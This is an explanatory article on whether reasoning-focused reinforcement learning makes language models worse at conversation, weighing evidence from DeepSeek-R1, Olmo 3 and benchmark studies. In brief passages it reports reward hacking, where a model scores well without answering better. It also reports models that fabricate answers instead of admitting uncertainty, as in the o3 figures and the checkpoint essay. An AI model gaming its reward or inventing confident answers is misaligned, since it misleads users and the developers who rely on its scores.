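# Does training language models for reasoning benchmarks make them worse at conversation?

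## How reasoning models are trained and what conversation requires

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a "token"). Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Since 2024, developers have trained them heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. The results include "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer and solve problems that earlier systems could not. Many users and some researchers say these models have become worse at ordinary conversation, with a stiffer tone, less attention to what the user asked for, and more formulaic prose.

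Judging that complaint requires both some knowledge of how developers build an assistant and a definition of "conversation" precise enough to measure.

### The stages of training

Training starts with a base model, which can only continue a text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since both are plausible continuations. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a typical sequence. The largest model trained first on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, which gave it most of its knowledge, and then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including reasoning and instruction following. All training after the base model is called post-training.

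Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Hired contractors wrote the examples for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports about 13,000 training prompts. Other models now write many of the examples, which has made far larger collections possible. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used about 2.3 million examples to fine-tune a family of models, and they released every stage of the training to the public.

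SFT trains the model on example answers but doesn't mark one acceptable answer as better than another. Preference training adds that comparison. Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings. The assistant then generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less compute because it trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. In both methods the comparisons cover the whole answer, so warmth, tact and style can count.

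Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as 1 if the model's final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it does not. For programming tasks, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applied this method directly to a base model, without SFT beforehand. The model's single-attempt success rate on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and it performed poorly at writing and open-ended questions. The base model had never been trained as an assistant, so this poor performance does not prove that RLVR made it worse at those tasks.

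### How the model learns from a group of answers

DeepSeek's algorithm for this stage, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to one problem (sixteen, in the case of *DeepSeek-R1*), and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then compares each answer with its group:

advantage of answer *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

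If four of sixteen answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive step or a clumsy phrase, and the argument that answer-only rewards harm conversation starts from this fact.

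If all sixteen answers are right, or all are wrong, no answer's score differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, therefore discarded groups in its reasoning stage if every answer failed or more than 80% succeeded. When a fraction *p* of the group is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*), so the only correct answer among sixteen gets about +3.87. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases.

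Two mechanisms limit how far training changes the model. One clips the size of each update, and the other penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. The penalty matters for conversation because it keeps the model close to its earlier manner of writing, and developers have loosened it. Its weight was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, while Chang and colleagues set it to zero in their reasoning stage. Removing the penalty allows the model's style to change more freely, but measurements are needed to determine whether it does.

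GRPO can use scores from any source. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used it with a trained reward model. A study of GRPO is therefore not always a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Real pipelines mix the stages

The order given above (base model, SFT, preference training, RLVR) is simplified for teaching, and few developers follow it exactly. The full DeepSeek-R1 model went through SFT, reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT that included writing and other non-reasoning material, and then more reinforcement learning. That final stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added rewards for general helpfulness only in the last 400. DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training against a reward model led to "reward hacking", in which a model finds ways to score well without answering better.

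Chang and colleagues ran eight stages in a row and put RLHF last, for much the same reason. *K2-Horizon* reverses the usual order. Its developers trained five specialist copies of the largest model by reinforcement learning, averaged their weights into one model, and then applied SFT. The copies specialised in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with knowing when to abstain. None specialised in general conversation. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists and then trained a single model to match their word probabilities. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, engineers who work on reasoning and agents often skip preference training altogether.

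Mixed pipelines make it difficult to tell which stage caused a change. RLVR can also affect a model indirectly, through training on the outputs of another model that went through it. Ettinger and colleagues took the worked examples for Olmo 3's SFT from two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For everyday chat prompts, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the reasoning and the reply. A checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one point in its training) from before Olmo 3's own reinforcement learning has therefore already learned to imitate a model that went through reinforcement learning. The essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* suggests this is probably true of most current models. If so, comparing checkpoints from before and after RLVR will tend to understate the total effect of reasoning training, whether good or bad.

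### Reasoning training and thinking mode

Many assistants have a switch, often labelled "thinking", that makes the model reason before it replies. *DeepSeek-V4* has three settings: no thinking, high and maximum. The switch changes how the model handles a particular request, but it does not undo the training, which has already altered the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

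Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, suppressed reasoning in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning models by inserting an empty thinking block, then compared the final answers with those given after reasoning. The answers were hardly any more varied without reasoning, but many were worse. Accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, fell by 32%, and the score on WildBench, a test of helpfulness on complex requests, fell from 4.6 to 1.4. The models had not practised answering this way, so the drop may not be as large in products with a proper setting for turning reasoning off. Lack of practice less easily explains why variety barely increased, which suggests that the narrowing lay in the models' weights.

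Olmo 3 Instruct replies without visible reasoning, but its training included a reasoning stage. Ettinger and colleagues built it on the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint because a trial had shown that this worked better. The average over ten benchmarks was 47.8 with the reasoning stage first and 44.5 without it. The score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 81.0 to 84.7, while the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, stayed at about 27. At least in this trial, imitating a reasoning model did not harm later training as a chat assistant.

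### Five parts of conversational competence

"Conversation" covers several abilities, and an average score can stay nearly the same while the scores for individual abilities change. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared training methods on a small Llama model. GRPO barely changed the average across eight categories, from 6.33 to 6.36, but the humanities score rose from 5.70 to 6.30 and the role-play score fell from 6.40 to 5.95. Differences of this size are weak evidence about role-play, but they are a good reason to assess each ability separately.

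Following instructions means doing what the user asked, in the form requested, throughout the conversation. Chang and colleagues give the example of a request for exactly three paragraphs, each under 40 words, with the word "therefore" appearing once. They also describe a user who mentions a shellfish allergy at the start of a chat and should not receive a shellfish recipe later. IFEval and IFBench test requests like the first, using constraints that a program can check, while Multi-Challenge tests whether a model keeps following instructions over several turns. Of the five parts, instruction following is the easiest to train directly with verifiable rewards.

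Tone and emotional support require responding to the person as well as to the request. If someone writes that their father is in hospital and asks for help with an email to their manager, a good reply acknowledges the news in a sentence and then drafts the email. A page of medical advice would be a bad reply, even if it were accurate. Tests typically present a message from someone in distress, or have another model play that person, and human raters or an LLM judge (a language model that scores answers) rate how warm and useful the reply was.

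In role-play, the model has to stay in character. A student preparing for a job interview might ask it to act as a sceptical interviewer, and the exercise fails if the model starts offering encouragement after the second question. Evaluators usually assign the model a persona, talk with it for several turns, and score whether the character stayed consistent and believable.

A model also needs to recognise that customs and values differ between communities, and to fit its answer to the people concerned. For example, a gift that suits a dinner at a colleague's home in Seoul may not suit one in Tehran. Some tests of cultural sensitivity compare the model's answers with those of people from the relevant culture. Others measure the range of views in the model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues sampled sixteen answers to each prompt from the PRISM dataset to see whether a model imposes a single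 perspective on contested topics.

Finally, conversation requires prose that sounds natural and varies from one occasion to the next. Two friends who each ask for a wedding toast should get different speeches. The creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark measures quality by having an LLM judge compare competing texts. Variety needs at least two measures, because a model that tells one story in many different words varies its wording but not its meaning. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in wording by counting the distinct word sequences across the answers. They measured variety in meaning by converting the answers into numerical summaries of their content and calculating how far apart those summaries were.

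AlpacaEval, which appears often in this literature, does not separate these abilities. A judge compares a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. Judges are imperfect, and the score also gives little indication of which ability has changed.

### Loss, generational decline and forgone gain

In this debate, "worse" can refer to three different comparisons. A *loss* means that a model does worse than its own checkpoint from before the training in question. A *generational decline* means that a new product does worse than the one it replaces, whatever the cause. A *forgone gain* means that a model does no worse than before, but worse than it would have done with different training at the same cost.

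In a hypothetical chat test scored from 0 to 100, a model scores 60 before RLVR on mathematics and 66 after it. It would have scored 75 if the developer had spent the same money on preference training instead. The developer's previous product, built on a different base model, scored 70. The score of 66 is a gain of 6 points over the model's own earlier checkpoint, a generational decline of 4 points from the previous product, and a forgone gain of 9 points compared with preference training. A customer who switches from the old product to the new one sees only the decline and could easily blame the mathematics training, even though it raised the new model's score.

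Yin and colleagues found that training a base model on mathematics improved its conversation, but less than training it on chat did. They trained copies of one base model on 5,000 prompts each, with the same optimizer. The base model scored 4.3 on AlpacaEval. The copy trained with RLVR on mathematics scored 29.9, and the copy trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 61.2. However, a base model has little conversational ability to lose, so we can't tell from this experiment what RLVR does to a finished assistant.

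Ettinger and colleagues recorded what looks more like a real loss when they extended the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300. Its IFEval score rose from 89.0 to 93.8, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, a drop well beyond the variation of about 1.2 points that they measured between repeated runs. The training mix included general chat as well as mathematics, code and instruction following, so the drop cannot be attributed to mathematics alone.

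Studies often lack the comparison needed to tell whether reasoning training caused a loss. Chang and colleagues raised their model's creative-writing score from 38.6 to 53.0 with a final RLHF stage, while the vendor's own model, built on the same base, scores 60.3. They don't report a creative-writing score from before the reasoning stages, so the model may have gotten worse during those stages, or it may never have scored above 38.6 before the RLHF stage.

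An older worry was the opposite, that training models to suit human preferences would lower their benchmark scores. Ouyang and colleagues found that preference training made InstructGPT far more popular with its human raters than the original GPT-3, but lowered its scores on tests of reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of capability from making a model behave as people want. Mixing in further training on the original pretraining text removed much of this loss without making the raters like the answers less. The term still mostly has that meaning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, uses it for the drop in mathematics and knowledge scores when a model learns to suit human preferences.

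## Three views of the trade-off

There are three views about why newer models seem worse at conversation to some people. The damage view is that reasoning training itself harms conversation. The neglect view is that reasoning training does little harm, but developers have focused on mathematics and code, so conversation has improved less than it could have. The measurement view is that much of the apparent decline comes from unreliable tests or from readers tiring of a familiar style.

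More than one of these views can be true. Reasoning training might harm role-play, for example, while most complaints about prose come from tired readers. Each view suggests a different remedy. A developer who accepts the damage view would limit reasoning training or go back to an earlier checkpoint. One who accepts the neglect view would add conversational training, and one who accepts the measurement view would fix the tests before changing any model.

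### The damage view: answer-only rewards

The case for damage starts with the reward. A program that checks only the final answer gives no credit for clarity, tact or register (the degree of formality that suits the listener). Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem posed in English, and two of them are correct:

| Answer | Result | Manner | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
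| A | Correct | Clear, explains each step in English | 1 | +1 |
| B | Correct | Curt, switches between English and Chinese | 1 | +1 |
| C | Wrong | Clear and courteous | 0 | −1 |
| D | Wrong | Muddled | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1. Training then encourages B's switching between languages as strongly as A's explanations, and discourages C's courtesy along with its mistake.

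Training that ignores manner will push it steadily in one direction only if manner correlates with correctness. If curt and full answers are correct equally often, the pushes for and against curtness cancel out over many problems, and the style drifts only by chance. Suppose instead that half of a large group of answers are curt and half are full, and that 60% of the curt ones and 40% of the full ones are correct. The average advantage is then 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 for curt answers and −0.2 for full ones, and training will shift the model towards curtness. The damage view therefore depends on a second premise, that some habits readers dislike correlate with right answers.

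DeepSeek found some evidence for that premise. In January 2025, the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* reported that the model's reasoning tended to mix languages, especially when the training problems were in several languages. DeepSeek added a second reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, to the reward for accuracy. In trials, this caused a "slight degradation" in performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable text. The drop suggests that mixing languages had helped the model a little, though DeepSeek did not report its size.

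With the same remedy, the four answers above would have summed rewards of 2, 1.6, 1 and 1 if 60% of the words in B's reasoning were English and the other three answers were entirely in English. The advantages would be about +1.41 for A, +0.47 for B, and −0.94 for C and D. B still gains because it is correct, but A now gains three times as much. This works because a program can count English words, but it can't measure tact in the same way.

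Two other admissions in the January 2025 paper bear on the damage view. The first is that R1-Zero, the version that skipped SFT, often left out formatting that would highlight the answer, in addition to producing hard-to-read reasoning that mixed languages. DeepSeek addressed this by first training the full R1 model on several thousand readable examples, each ending in a summary.

DeepSeek also acknowledged that R1 was worse than DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose assistant, at multi-turn dialogue, complex role-play, calling software tools and producing structured data. The two models share a base model, so this comparison is closer than most between products. The version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 no longer lists multi-turn dialogue and role-play among R1's weaknesses.

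However, V3 is not an earlier checkpoint of R1, so R1's weakness is not a loss in the sense defined above. DeepSeek also gave R1 about 600,000 reasoning examples and only 200,000 others in its main round of SFT, a mix that fits the neglect view just as well. R1 scored higher than V3 on two tests of general requests, AlpacaEval (87.6 against 70.0) and Arena-Hard (92.3 against 85.5), and slightly lower on IFEval (83.3 against 86.1). None of the benchmarks in that comparison tests role-play or long dialogue, so the paper gives no figures for the weaknesses it describes.

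### The proposal to go back to an earlier checkpoint

An August 2026 essay in the newsletter Inspecting Intelligence, *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, proposes that if reasoning training does damage, a copy of the model from before that training might be better for some kinds of work. The essay is about philosophy, strategy and other open-ended research, which overlaps only partly with everyday conversation, but the mechanisms it describes would affect both.

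The essay describes three ways RLVR could do harm. It may narrow a model's range of ideas, so that asking the same question many times yields fewer distinct ones. It may also teach models to stop admitting uncertainty, because "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly gets an average reward of 0.1 by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. The habit could spread to questions without a settled answer, such as which moral theory is correct. Finally, the writing may become formulaic and compressed in ways that are hard to notice. The essay treats this harm as the least serious, since formulaic writing can still contain sound reasoning.

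As evidence of the second harm, the essay cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. Both are reasoning models, so comparing them doesn't show how either would have done without reasoning training.

The essay makes the modest proposal that developers save copies of a model before and after each major kind of training. They probably keep intermediate checkpoints already, to resume interrupted training. Researchers could then compare the copies on forecasting questions that have since been resolved. Trained philosophers could also grade the reasoning in open-ended answers, checking whether the model weighed alternatives and noticed false premises, such as the claim that Gödel proved arithmetic inconsistent. Researchers could start without the large developers' help by using open model families that include base,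 instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. If an earlier checkpoint did better, developers could train a separate model for these tasks.

The essay's author concedes that, to their knowledge, no one has made the comparison. Developers interleave the stages of training, so there may be no model that clearly predates reasoning training. Output had begun to narrow before RLVR, and some of the variety that disappeared was bad answers. The author also suspects that much of the missing variety is suppressed rather than lost, because sampling many answers, or asking for several candidates at once, brings it back. Asking for a different style works less reliably, and the old habits often return. An earlier checkpoint would also lack some of what reasoning training provides, such as the ability to hold a long argument together and check its steps. The author therefore suggests that one model might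 generate ideas and another criticise them.

The concession about timing is the most awkward for the damage view because it points to a different cause. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, attributes the sameness of AI writing to preference training and instruction tuning. Mode collapse means that a model's answers settle into a few forms, and one of the page's examples is a model that refuses to write poems without rhyme. The blogger Sean Goedecke suspects that ChatGPT's grating style came from human raters who liked punchy answers, developers chasing popularity rankings, or the training data. He found the style less marked in the reasoning models o1 and o3 than in GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model. That is one reader's impression, but if reasoning training were the main cause of the style, it should be more marked in o1 and o3.

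### The neglect view: models improve at what earns reward

Supporters of the neglect view accept that a mathematics checker gives no credit for tact. They deny that much follows from this. Training on mathematics leaves conversation roughly where it was, or even improves it, and conversation lags because developers give it less practice. DeepSeek's own training run is a useful test, because Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, published scores for each intermediate model. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are checkpoints on the way to R1:

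| Model | Most recent training | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, straight from the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT on several thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | New SFT on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
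| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 and Dev2 give the clearest comparison, because the model went through little besides reasoning training between them. Its score rose by 15 points on AIME and 5.7 on AlpacaEval, fell by 3.8 on Arena-Hard, and hardly changed on IFEval. Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning training had "limited influence" on benchmarks of user preference. Supporters of the damage view could cite the fall on Arena-Hard, but they would also have to explain the rise on AlpacaEval.

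When DeepSeek did reward conversation, in the last step, the AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points, Arena-Hard rose by 16.7, and AIME rose slightly. These results are evidence against a severe trade-off, at least on tests of single requests. They don't measure role-play or long dialogue, where DeepSeek had admitted weaknesses in January.

The table's rise in scores from Dev2 to Dev3 is poor evidence of whether general examples can repair a model that reasoning training has already damaged. DeepSeek made Dev3 by going back to the base model and training it on a new collection of examples, with reasoning supplied by Dev2, rather than by training Dev2 further. Dev3 could therefore inherit harm from Dev2 only through those examples.

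The neglect view must also specify what reasoning training lacks. It could be a suitable reward, suitable requests, or both. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. When they trained their model on competition mathematics, replacing the answer checker with a reward model raised its AlpacaEval score only from 29.9 to 34.3. On questions from many fields, mostly scientific, the same change raised the score from 35.1 to 47.8, still short of the 61.2 from training on chat requests. Correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in manner, so a better reward has little effect unless the requests allow better and worse ways of responding. Adding more checkable questions did not help either. Another model, trained with an answer checker on 46 times as many questions from many fields, scored 30.3.

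These results don't rule out that long reasoning is itself bad for conversation, perhaps because it encourages a model to treat every message as a problem to solve. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested this directly in *Language Models That Think, Chat Better*. They first confirmed part of the complaint by showing that open reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics scored below ordinary assistants on WildBench. They then trained small Llama and Qwen models to reason before answering everyday requests, using a reward model to score the replies. For comparison, they trained a second version of each model with the same requests and reward model but no reasoning.

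The reasoning models usually did better. The version built on Llama's 8-billion-parameter assistant averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks with reasoning and 35.8 without it, and its creative-writing scores were almost equal, at 84.3 and 83.6. But when the researchers started from the Llama base model instead, reasoning lowered the creative-writing score from 84.2 to 80.9. Overall, the results count against the idea that reasoning makes models worse at conversation.

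Reinforcement learning also changed how the models planned. Before training, the best model tended to draw up a checklist of sections and work through it. Afterwards, it more often listed the user's constraints, grouped related ideas, and revised earlier parts of its plan. Bhaskar and colleagues compare the new habits to those of good writers.

The results depended heavily on the choice of requests and reward model. The model built on the Llama base had a chat average of 35.4 when trained on conversational requests from real users, and 25.5 when trained on a random sample from a general training collection, which contained many mathematics problems and attempts to provoke unsafe answers. A weaker reward model lowered the average to 14.8. A developer who adds a little chat data and a mediocre reward model to a reasoning recipe may therefore see little benefit and could wrongly conclude that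 reasoning training and chat training conflict.

Developers had practical reasons to favour mathematics and code. A program can check an answer almost for free, while human preferences are expensive to collect. DeepSeek avoided reward models when it trained R1-Zero because of reward hacking and the extra computing needed to retrain them. The earlier-checkpoint essay expresses doubt that philosophical quality can just be added to the things being rewarded, because a model trained to please an AI judge will drift towards the judge's existing views. That objection also applies to conversation, though less strongly, since most people can tell whether a reply helped them.

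### The measurement view: tests and tired readers

Supporters of the measurement view question the evidence of decline, partly because most chat benchmarks rely on an LLM judge and scores depend heavily on which judge is used. When Yin and colleagues replaced their usual judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval score of their chat-trained model fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and that of their mathematics-trained model fell from 29.9 to 8.9. A reader who compared scores from the two judges would see a large decline in a model that had not changed.

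The same experiment also limits the argument. The choice of judge changed the size of the chat-trained model's lead, but the model stayed ahead under both judges. It also stayed ahead on Arena-Hard, by 77.0 to 62.8, after a correction for length and formatting.

The other part of the case is that people have tired of a familiar style, as an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon argued in July 2026. On this account, readers can come to dislike a model's prose even if it stays as good as it was. A reader enjoys a new model's style at first, but after a few weeks begins to notice its recurring phrases everywhere. When the next model has a similar style, the reader finds it stale from the first day and concludes that it writes worse than the old one did.

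Heavier use alone could produce this effect. If a phrase appears in one out of twenty replies, someone who reads ten replies a month sees it about once every two months, while someone who reads forty replies a day sees it about twice a day.

The exposure argument requires models to have recognisable styles, and they do. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time on unseen texts, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier may pick up patterns that no person would notice, but people also seem to learn to recognise models' styles quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* quotes a critic who thought about ten samples were enough to recognise DeepSeek-R1's fiction on sight, partly because it often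 italicises the last word of a sentence.

The exposure argument also requires that recognition spoils enjoyment, and the evidence for this is mostly personal testimony. In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI progress, described reading summaries from Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from web sources. At first they seemed dense with information and pleasant to read. Later Ruthenis decided that most of them had been "AI slop underneath anyway" and stopped enjoying them. This account only partly fits the exposure argument, because familiarity can make readers better judges as well as unfair ones. Ruthenis came to believe that the writing had never been good, rather than growing tired of good writing.

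Exposure can't explain every complaint, because some habits do become more common. One example is ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", which, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, seemed to grow more frequent over several releases. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage that personality, because the reward had consistently given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures.

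Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports OpenAI's explanation that once training has rewarded a stylistic habit, later training can spread it, especially if developers reuse the model's answers as examples for SFT or preference training. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the habit too.

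The goblins are also a problem for the other two views. The faulty reward was for style, so the answer-only argument does not apply to it. The goblins were a side effect of OpenAI's attempt to make the model's manner more appealing, so neglect of conversation does not explain them either.

Exposure and real change can also reinforce each other. If training makes a model's replies more alike, readers will learn its habits and tire of them sooner. A survey of long-time users could not separate the two effects. A better test would show old and new replies, unlabelled and in random order, to people who have rarely used either model. If experienced users prefer the old replies but these people do not, exposure is the more likely explanation.

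### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations on four disputed points.

| Disputed point | Damage view | Neglect view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training only on mathematics cause a loss? | Yes, and longer training causes a larger one | Little or none, though scores stay below what chat training would achieve | Apparent losses shrink when the tests improve |
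| Do all five parts of competence move together? | The parts that a program cannot check fall together | Each part depends on how much training it receives | Results vary with the type of test |
| Does lost behaviour return on request? | Only partly | Yes, if the model had learned it before | Yes, because the ability never went away |
| Does added conversational training cost reasoning? | Yes | Little, apart from the extra computing | Little, and part of the gain in chat scores may reflect the judge's taste |

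To test for a loss of conversational ability, researchers have to take a model that can already hold a conversation and train it further on mathematics alone. Yin and colleagues ran a small version of this test, and the model's scores on two chat benchmarks moved in opposite directions, falling from 61.2 to 52.2 on AlpacaEval and rising from 79.4 to 80.2 on Arena-Hard. Even a clear fall would leave the cause uncertain, since almost any narrow training can make a model forget other things. The answer-only argument implies more specifically that rewarding final answers does more harm than an equal amount of training on well-written solutions to the same problems.

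The five parts of conversation may not move together. Neither the damage view nor the neglect view implies that instruction following must suffer, since programs can check much of it. The two views disagree about tone, role-play, cultural sensitivity and prose, which should get worse if reasoning training does damage and stay roughly level if developers have merely neglected them. Conversational training can also improve some parts while making others worse. Bhaskar and colleagues raised a Qwen assistant's chat average from 23.1 to 39.2, but its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 28.2 to 20.1. Most of that fall came in the SFT stage, before reinforcement learning began.

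The weakest of the four tests is whether behaviour returns on request. Supporters of the damage view can accept, as in the earlier-checkpoint essay, that much of the change is suppression, and the neglect view is compatible with a model being unable to recover abilities it never learned. The result matters more for users than for the theory. The harm is small if one sentence of instruction restores a warm tone for a whole conversation, but considerable if the user has to repeat the instruction every few turns, even though the model still has the ability.

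The fourth point depends on whether the habits that readers dislike help the model to reason. DeepSeek's model lost a little accuracy when it was made to keep to one language, which suggests that at least one of these habits, mixing languages, does help. But R1's mathematics scores held up through the final stage, when DeepSeek rewarded general helpfulness, although that stage also included reasoning problems. On the neglect view, training for conversation could still limit gains in mathematics by using computing time that could have gone to mathematics. To detect this, researchers would have to compare training recipes that use the same total computing time.

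## How a test can show a decline that is not there

Researchers have to check these predictions with test scores, but a score can fall even though the model is as capable as before, or hold steady while the model gets worse. Some causes of misleading scores are especially likely to matter after heavy training on mathematics or code.

### Answers that the scoring program misses

Most tests of knowledge are multiple choice. A program searches the model's reply for a letter and compares it with the correct one. If the program finds no letter, it marks the reply wrong, even if the reply contains the right answer in another form.

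Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, which compared nearly 30 models with their own earlier checkpoints. Their prompt told each model to think step by step and finish with a line such as "Answer: B". Models trained on large amounts of reasoning about code often didn't follow this format. Some put the answer inside Python code, and some replied with a number instead of a letter when the options were numbers. Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B, one of these models, appeared to have forgotten the answers to about 18% of the questions. Harmon and colleagues warn that such figures depend heavily on how the program extracts the answers.

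The prompt can also make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. Harmon and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of base models with extra training on code. When they asked the questions in a chat format without examples, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, largely because they wrote code around their answers. When the prompt included a few worked examples, they seemed to have forgotten much less. The weights were the same in both tests, so lost knowledge can't explain the difference.

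When a scoring program misses a correct answer, whether the zero is an artifact depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Suppose the question is 3 × 5, the options are A) 12, B) 15, C) 18 and D) 21, and the model replies "15". The model got the arithmetic right, so a zero for arithmetic is an artifact. But if the prompt asked for a letter, the model did fail to follow an instruction. The zero is an artifact as a measure of both arithmetic and instruction following only if the model did what the prompt asked and the program still missed the answer, for example because it could not read a letter in bold.

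Both kinds of failure may have occurred in an experiment by Huang, Wang and colleagues (*RSI Arena*, 2026). Ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, and people compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model had written them. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Huang and colleagues measured progress on a scale from 0, for the base model, to 100, for the assistant Nvidia had built from the same base.

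The model trained by one agent, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, fell from 57 to 39 on this scale during the three extra days. Much of the fall came from missing "Answer:" lines. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, 1,435 of the model's 1,584 answers lacked the line, up from 80. Meanwhile, the model's rating from human voters rose from 92 points below Nvidia's assistant to 24 points below. (A gap of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win about 64% of votes.) But its score on IFBench also fell, from 25.0 to 16.3, a drop of about 26 of the test's 300 prompts. So the model probably did get worse at following precise instructions, even as people came to like its answers more.

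A score far below the level of guessing is a strong sign of lost answers. The model trained by another agent, Step 5 Preview, scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among the four options would score 25%. It had left out the "Answer:" line 1,504 times. A less obvious case comes from Harmon and colleagues, who estimate that, after allowing for guesses, a Llama model could answer 30.5% of their mathematics questions before further training on mathematics and 15.0% afterwards. They don't explain the drop, but such training is unlikely to halve a model's mathematical ability, so lost answers are a plausible cause.

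Reasoning models can also lose points by reaching the length limit before they give an answer. One agent in *RSI Arena*, Muse Spark 1.3, trained its model on long chains of reasoning. The model scored 66.7 on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, against 21.7 for Nvidia's assistant with its reasoning switched off. However, 19.2% of its answers across all the benchmarks hit the length limit, even when the limit was 65,536 tokens. A higher limit would raise its scores, but the problem also occurred outside the benchmarks. In 8.6% of its answers to human voters, the model used up its allowance on reasoning and the website had to ask it for a final answer. The voters ranked it eighth of the ten models.

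### Averages and lucky guesses

An average can hide losses as well as exaggerate them. If a model forgets the answers to ten questions out of a hundred and learns the answers to ten others, its score does not change. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare results question by question:

- *Forgetting* is the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it.
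- *Backward transfer* is the share that it answered incorrectly before and correctly after.

The change in a model's accuracy is backward transfer (the share of questions it becomes able to answer) minus forgetting (the share it becomes unable to answer). On logic questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model appears almost unchanged by its extra training on code. Harmon and colleagues estimate that it could answer 52.5% of the questions before that training and 51.9% after. But it had lost the ability to answer 9.5% of them and gained the ability to answer another 9.7%.

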